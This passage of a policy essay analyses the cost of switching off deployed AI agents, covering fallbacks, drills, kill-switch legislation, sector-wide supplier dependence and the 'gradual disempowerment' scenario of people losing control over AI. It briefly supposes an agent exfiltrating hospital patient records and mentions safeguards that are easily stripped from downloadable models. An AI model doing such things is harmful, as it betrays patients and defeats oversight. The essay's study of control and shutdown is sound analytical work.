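| NIST framework and the joint guidance | Voluntary | Advised | Advised | In general terms |

The two best-known measures, the AI Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, do the least to reduce the cost of a shutdown. The unprepared retailer could already turn off its agent in seconds, so a better switch would not change its break-even probability of 10%. A mandatory switch mainly helps where stopping a system is technically difficult or slow, as it may well be for a developer with models running in many data centres.

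Requiring an off switch could make shutdown more harmful. Mark Beall, the president of The AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that developers who can shut down their agents will release them faster and into "higher-stakes markets" (Lieu's office quotes the whole statement). If Beall is right, more hospitals and power companies will depend on AI because it has an off switch, and switching it off will do more harm. That is a reason to require a fallback along with the switch.

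DORA and the trading rules are the most useful models because they require companies to arrange for the work to continue. The smallest change that would bring the AI Kill Switch Act closer to them would be to make its provision on backups a duty rather than something to consider. Since developers can't build their customers' fallbacks, they could instead be required to keep an earlier model running and to include in contracts the fallback requirement that O'Brien and colleagues recommend for safety-critical customers. The contracts could also require regular tests.

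### The case against compulsory drills

A law that required drills for every AI component would waste a lot of money. Suppose the retailer has 40 AI features and has to drill each one every quarter at $20,000 a time, for a total of $3.2 million a year. If only three of the features matter much, all but $240,000 of that buys almost nothing. Limiting the duty to critical functions, as DORA does for exit plans, would avoid most of this waste, but it would give companies a reason to describe their functions as unimportant.

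Compulsory drills may also turn into paperwork. Managers already have reasons to stage easy drills, and the risk of a fine for failing would give them another. A regulator that accepts a signed form won't learn, for example, that a hospital ward's yearly drill reaches each nurse only once in four years. It would do better to ask for results, such as how long the decision took and what stopped working, and to penalise companies for hiding faults but not for finding them. The AI Kill Switch Act would exempt companies' confidential submissions from freedom-of-information requests. A similar rule for drill reports might make companies more honest, but it would also keep researchers from finding out whether drills work.

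The most serious objection is that someone who gained control of a developer's off switch could stop the work of thousands of companies, or threaten to. Developers can already stop their own models, so legally requiring them to have that ability adds little to this danger. Giving a government office the ability to stop models remotely would add much more. The AI Kill Switch Act avoids that by having the company carry out the order itself. The company would still need a quick way to tell a real order from a forged one, which it could practise in a drill.

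A government could also misuse the power lawfully. Under the bill, a developer has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, and the department has five days to answer. The system stays off in the meantime, so a groundless order could keep it off for a week before the department has to answer. The developer's customers have no right to ask for reconsideration. A week without its agent would cost the unprepared retailer $7.12 million and the prepared one $712,000.

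A fallback therefore limits the damage from a stolen or misused switch as well as from a justified shutdown. It may also make officials more willing to order a shutdown on weak evidence, because fewer customers would complain.

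## Can switching off stay affordable as AI improves and spreads?

A company's AI could become harder to switch off every year even if the company has a working fallback, regular drills and a supervisor who is free to act. The hourly loss during a shutdown is the value of the AI's work minus the value of the fallback's, so it grows as the AI improves, even if the fallback works as well as ever.

Suppose an AI component does work worth $10 an hour and its fallback does work worth $8. Switching off the AI loses $2 an hour. If better models raise the value of the AI's work to $100 an hour and the fallback stays the same, switching off loses $92 an hour, and the fallback preserves 8% of the value instead of 80%.

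Some gaps may already be this wide. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), Mozilla used frontier AI (the most advanced models) to fix 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. If Mozilla went back to its old methods, it would presumably fix about 21 a month. The lasting difference may be smaller, though, because that month was spent clearing old bugs.

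The retailer example shows how a wider gap affects the decision. Suppose the agent's work is worth $40,000 an hour today, a fallback prepared in advance is worth $36,000 an hour, and an improvised one is worth nothing. The agent's work then becomes ten times as valuable.

| | Today | Agent worth ten times as much | Agent worth ten times as much and able to do ten times the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
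| Possible harm | $20 million | $20 million | $200 million |
| Break-even probability, unprepared | 10% | 82% | 8.2% |
| Break-even probability, prepared | 1% | 73% | 7.3% |

If the possible harm stays at $20 million, neither retailer should switch off unless it is nearly sure of the danger. A more capable agent with more authority can probably do more harm, so the last column may be more realistic, but harm and value may not grow at the same rate. In both columns with the better agent, preparation no longer makes the retailer much more willing to switch off. It still saves $1.8 million per shutdown, as it does today, so it may still be worth buying.

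The objection is weaker for work whose value is limited. For example, a better model doesn't make an answer about a lost parcel worth ten times as much. The gap widens most where AI does things that people can't do at all, or can't do at nearly the same volume.

A fallback can also become less effective even if it stays the same. A bank's staff may repair software by hand as fast as ever, but attackers with AI will find its weaknesses sooner. The Bank of England expects financial companies to need much faster and more frequent repairs even in its most favourable scenario. In that scenario, they would also depend more on a handful of AI suppliers for their defences.

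### An older AI as the fallback

An older version of the AI improves as the AI does, only later. Growth from $10 to $100 an hour over four years is a factor of about 1.78 a year, so a version six months old would be worth about $75. Switching to it loses $25 an hour instead of $92. If the AI's value *V* grows by a factor *g* each year and the fallback is *a* years behind, the hourly loss is

*V* × (1 − *g*^(−*a*)).

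At this rate of growth, the loss stays at a quarter of the AI's value however good the AI becomes.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the older version has the same fault. Switching to it then prevents 70% of the expected harm for $25 an hour. Switching from the older version to human staff would prevent the remaining 30% but cost another $67 an hour. That second switch costs about six times as much per unit of harm prevented, so its break-even probability is about six times as high. A company would switch to the older version on weak evidence, but would then be reluctant to switch to human staff.

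A year-old version would be worth only $56 an hour, but it would be more likely to predate the fault. Another supplier's newest model would lose less value and probably share fewer flaws, though it could still fail for the same reason if, for example, both models read the same corrupted database. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, members from banking, technology companies and research said that speed, autonomy and shared dependencies can cause related failures within and between financial firms even where the underlying models differ.

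### Keeping essential work within people's reach

A company could instead limit how much it lets the AI do. If it held the AI to $20 worth of work an hour, a 40-hour shutdown would cost $480 instead of $3,680. But the company would give up $80 worth of work for every hour the AI ran, or about $700,000 a year. Limiting all of the AI's work this way makes no commercial sense. A limit is reasonable only for work such as ambulance dispatch, where an interruption could do harm that money can't repair.

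Separating essential work from convenient work is much cheaper. The energy supplier's staff can already handle all its urgent cases about lost heating and power, and better models don't increase the number of those cases. The AI might also plan each customer's electricity use and negotiate prices overnight, which could become far more valuable than answering messages. Losing that for a week would be expensive, but it wouldn't leave anyone without heating.

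The $92 remains after this separation, but it consists of lost income and convenience, which a company can weigh against a danger. The separation also lets the supplier stop the convenient work first.

British financial regulators already make a similar distinction, using the term "important business services" for services whose disruption could threaten financial stability or a firm's soundness. The Bank of England is considering whether firms should have stronger ways to recover the most critical of these. One possibility is a "stand-in facility" that provides a minimum level of service while the main system is down.

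Systems that start out as merely convenient tend to become essential. Google's test servers became essential to other services without their owners intending it, and an AI that plans electricity use could end up deciding which homes get an engineer first. A shutdown may also stop more than intended. Some members of the consortium gave the example of a kill switch that shuts off one system and thereby holds up payments across the financial system. A company can test the separation by switching off everything it has labelled convenient and checking whether the essential work continues.

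### When a whole sector switches at once

A fallback can pass every drill at one company and still fail when the company's competitors need it too. Suppose ten insurers each send 1,000 requests a minute to supplier A, and all ten name supplier B as their fallback. B has room for 3,000 more requests a minute. Any one insurer can move its work to B in a drill and get normal service. If A withdraws its model because the model is dangerous, all ten move at once, and B can handle only 30% of their requests.

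Relying on reserve staff has the same problem. An agency with 200 trained temporary staff could promise 50 to each of the ten insurers and keep its promise whenever only one insurer called, but not if all ten called at once.

Each insurer's estimate of its shutdown cost will then be too low. Suppose each loses $5,000 an hour during its drill on B and would lose $40,000 an hour with no fallback. The drill results add up to $50,000 an hour for the sector. But if B can take only 30% of the work, each insurer loses about $29,500 an hour and the sector about $295,000, nearly six times as much. A developer deciding whether to withdraw a model needs the larger figure, which no customer can work out alone.

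Reserving capacity in a contract helps only if the supplier hasn't sold the same reserve to several customers. Suppose one supplier has 60% of a market and two others have 20% each. If the largest withdraws its model and the others split its customers equally, each will need two and a half times its normal capacity. Instead of leaving the extra computers idle until then, they could use them to train new models and agree in advance to interrupt the training in an emergency. Someone would still have to decide whose work came first, and hospitals should probably get capacity without having to outbid customers such as film studios.

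#### What financial regulators have found

According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), European Central Bank research concluded that relying on the same technology can expose institutions to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks. For example, one bank's fraud checks and another's credit scoring could stop at the same time if both banks rent the same model. The researchers called for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical suppliers.

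The Bank of England includes switching off among the dangers. In one of its scenarios, a supplier shuts down a shared service as a precaution, which disrupts several financial institutions at once. In its worst case, suppliers can't help all their affected customers at the same time, and the disruption spreads to payments and trading.

The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June report that companies have few alternatives for both AI models and the computing power that runs them. Members based this partly on a survey of their own professional network, so it is weak evidence about the whole industry. They also described a shortage of people with AI skills, including people who can oversee AI systems. In a shared emergency, every company would be looking for the same experts.

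Nobody yet has a good record of which firms depend on which suppliers. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, said in a press release that the monitoring of AI was still at an early stage, held back by missing data and inconsistent definitions (FSB, 2025). *New York tells banks to find their single points of failure* (Pape, 2026) reported that in September 2026 New York's financial regulator asked companies to identify where several critical functions rely on one supplier, which its earlier guidance had not asked them to do.

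Britain has a legal regime for supervising outside suppliers that are critical to finance. The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) quotes Meg Hillier, chair of the parliamentary Treasury Committee, complaining in April that these powers were "sitting unused". A minister told the committee that the government expected to make its first decisions that year on which suppliers to include. The Bank of England's financial policy committee judged in April that companies had not yet deployed agents in ways that threatened the whole financial system, so choosing suppliers early would be much easier than waiting.

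#### A drill for a whole sector

The Bank of England is working to add AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests, and says these will probably need to give more weight to disruption at many firms at once. It already runs cyber stress tests of the whole financial system. UK Finance's *Frontier AI implications financial stability* (2026), a trade association summary, mentions two other candidates, CBEST and STAR-FS. Both involve attacking one firm's systems at a time, so neither would reveal that ten firms had chosen the same fallback.

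In a first exercise, every company could give the regulator a sealed list of its fallbacks and the capacity it expects from each. Adding up the lists would show which suppliers and staffing agencies had promised more capacity than they have. The companies could then all move a tenth of their work to their fallbacks during the same quiet hour while the suppliers measured the load.

Such an exercise would begin with a sudden withdrawal, but some faults cause damage slowly. The consortium's members distinguished failures that spread within minutes of an outage from errors that build up across firms and show up only when someone compares the firms' results. If one widely used model wrongly rejects an extra 1% of loan applicants, no single bank may notice. A regulator could plant such a pattern in simulated data from ten banks and measure how long anyone took to find it.

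### Rivals that don't prepare

Preparation costs money every year, and a competitor can save that money by not preparing. Suppose the retailer has yearly sales of $200 million and makes a profit of $6 million after spending $1 million on spare staff, a second supplier and practice. A rival with the same sales and no such spending could cut its prices by half a percent and still make the same $6 million. If no serious warning comes for five years, the retailer's shareholders will reasonably ask what they have paid for. They have paid partly to protect customers and strangers, who don't contribute to the cost.

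In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect this pressure to become severe. They argue that companies which insist on strict human oversight will probably fall behind those that hand substantial control to AI, perhaps until they can no longer compete. They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which companies and workers stop investing in human skills once they expect AI to take over a task. A student who expects AI to handle insurance claims won't spend years learning to handle them. There may therefore be fewer people who could do the work if the AI were switched off, even before any company has dismissed its staff.

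The pressure varies by industry. At the consortium's February meeting, some members thought financial firms were spending quickly because they saw an advantage in being first with AI. Others doubted that being first matters as much in finance as in technology, and thought access to good data and control over it mattered more. Some customers may also pay for reliability. For example, a hospital choosing between two suppliers could ask both for the results of their last drill.

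Competition puts more pressure on companies to cut spare staff than to cut drills. Quarterly drills would cost the retailer $80,000 a year, so a rival that skips them gains little advantage. A company might therefore keep the drills but cut the staff it needs to pass them. If it runs the drills honestly, the next one will show the effect of those cuts.

A rule that applies to every company in a market removes much of a rival's advantage, although it doesn't bind competitors abroad. Companies could also share a trained reserve team. If ten retailers split the cost equally, each would pay a tenth as much. The team could step in when one retailer's agent failed because of its own faulty instructions, but it would be far too small if all ten had to stop the same model. The Bank of England is asking whether the financial industry needs more cooperation of this kind, and sees a case for shared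 defences that smaller firms couldn't afford alone.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI system seizes it.

The argument starts with why economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on people. Companies need workers, and about 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, which gives people money to spend. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI does the work instead, companies and governments have less need to keep people prosperous or content.

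Trouble in one area can then spread to others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence politics. A government could support people who have lost their wages, but it would then be paying its citizens instead of depending on their taxes, and might have less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues think such changes could reinforce one another until people could no longer reverse them, or perhaps even meet their basic needs.

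There is no obvious moment in this process for an organisation to use its off switch. Each AI component may work as intended, without setting off any alarm. The retailer can apply the break-even rule correctly every year and leave its agent on every time. If millions of organisations do the same, they may all end up unable to switch their AI off, even though each decision was right by the organisation's own calculation.

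Kulveit and colleagues discuss remedies such as mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on income from AI, but expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. The more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to evade it. A rule that made companies use a human fallback one day a month would be a minor nuisance when the gap was $2 an hour, but at $92 many companies would look for a way to appear to comply without using the fallback.

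#### Replies to the argument

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that technical progress continues without interruption while people lose power. The criticism is fair, because people who lose their income can stop buying, strike or vote for restrictions while they still have some influence, and any of these could slow the development of AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between companies and between countries to weaken such resistance. The main dispute is probably over how quickly people would notice and react, which nobody can settle from theory alone.

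Another reply is that better AI could solve the problem. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a blog post that largely supports the paper, identifies no good solution and argues that current technical plans are necessary but not sufficient. A commenter on the version posted to the forum LessWrong disputed this and pointed to corrigibility, meaning that an AI system accepts correction and shutdown. Corrigible systems would certainly help people who had decided to change course. But the paper's concern is that no one will decide to, because every step away from human control brings some benefit, so even a perfectly obedient system would stay on if its owner would lose too much by stopping it.

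*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts an important part of the argument, that cultures have had to keep people economically productive to survive. That constraint disappears if AI makes human labour obsolete. People would then have to protect their interests deliberately, because the economy would no longer depend on their work.

The dispute affects which fallback to choose. An older AI may solve the retailer's problem at a reasonable cost, but it does nothing about gradual disempowerment, because it involves people no more than the main system does. A human fallback at least keeps some people who understand the work and could direct it, but it can't preserve workers' bargaining power if a company needs them for only two days a year.

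Drills could still make the trend easier to see. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure human influence, for example by tracking what share of major company decisions AI makes. If hospitals, banks and power companies reported each year how much of their essential work people could still do for a week without AI, a steady fall would be an early warning.

### Harm beyond the reach of a drill

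Practising a shutdown can't undo harm that happens before anyone detects it, such as an agent copying a hospital's patient records to a criminal's computer. It also doesn't help when a system is running where its operator can't reach it, whether someone stole the model or downloaded it legally.

Withdrawing a model also achieves less when anyone can download one that is nearly as capable. The Bank of England cites evidence that downloadable models may be only four to eight months behind the best private ones, and that they often have safeguards that are easy to remove. A developer that withdraws a new model to keep criminals from misusing it may therefore delay them by less than a year.
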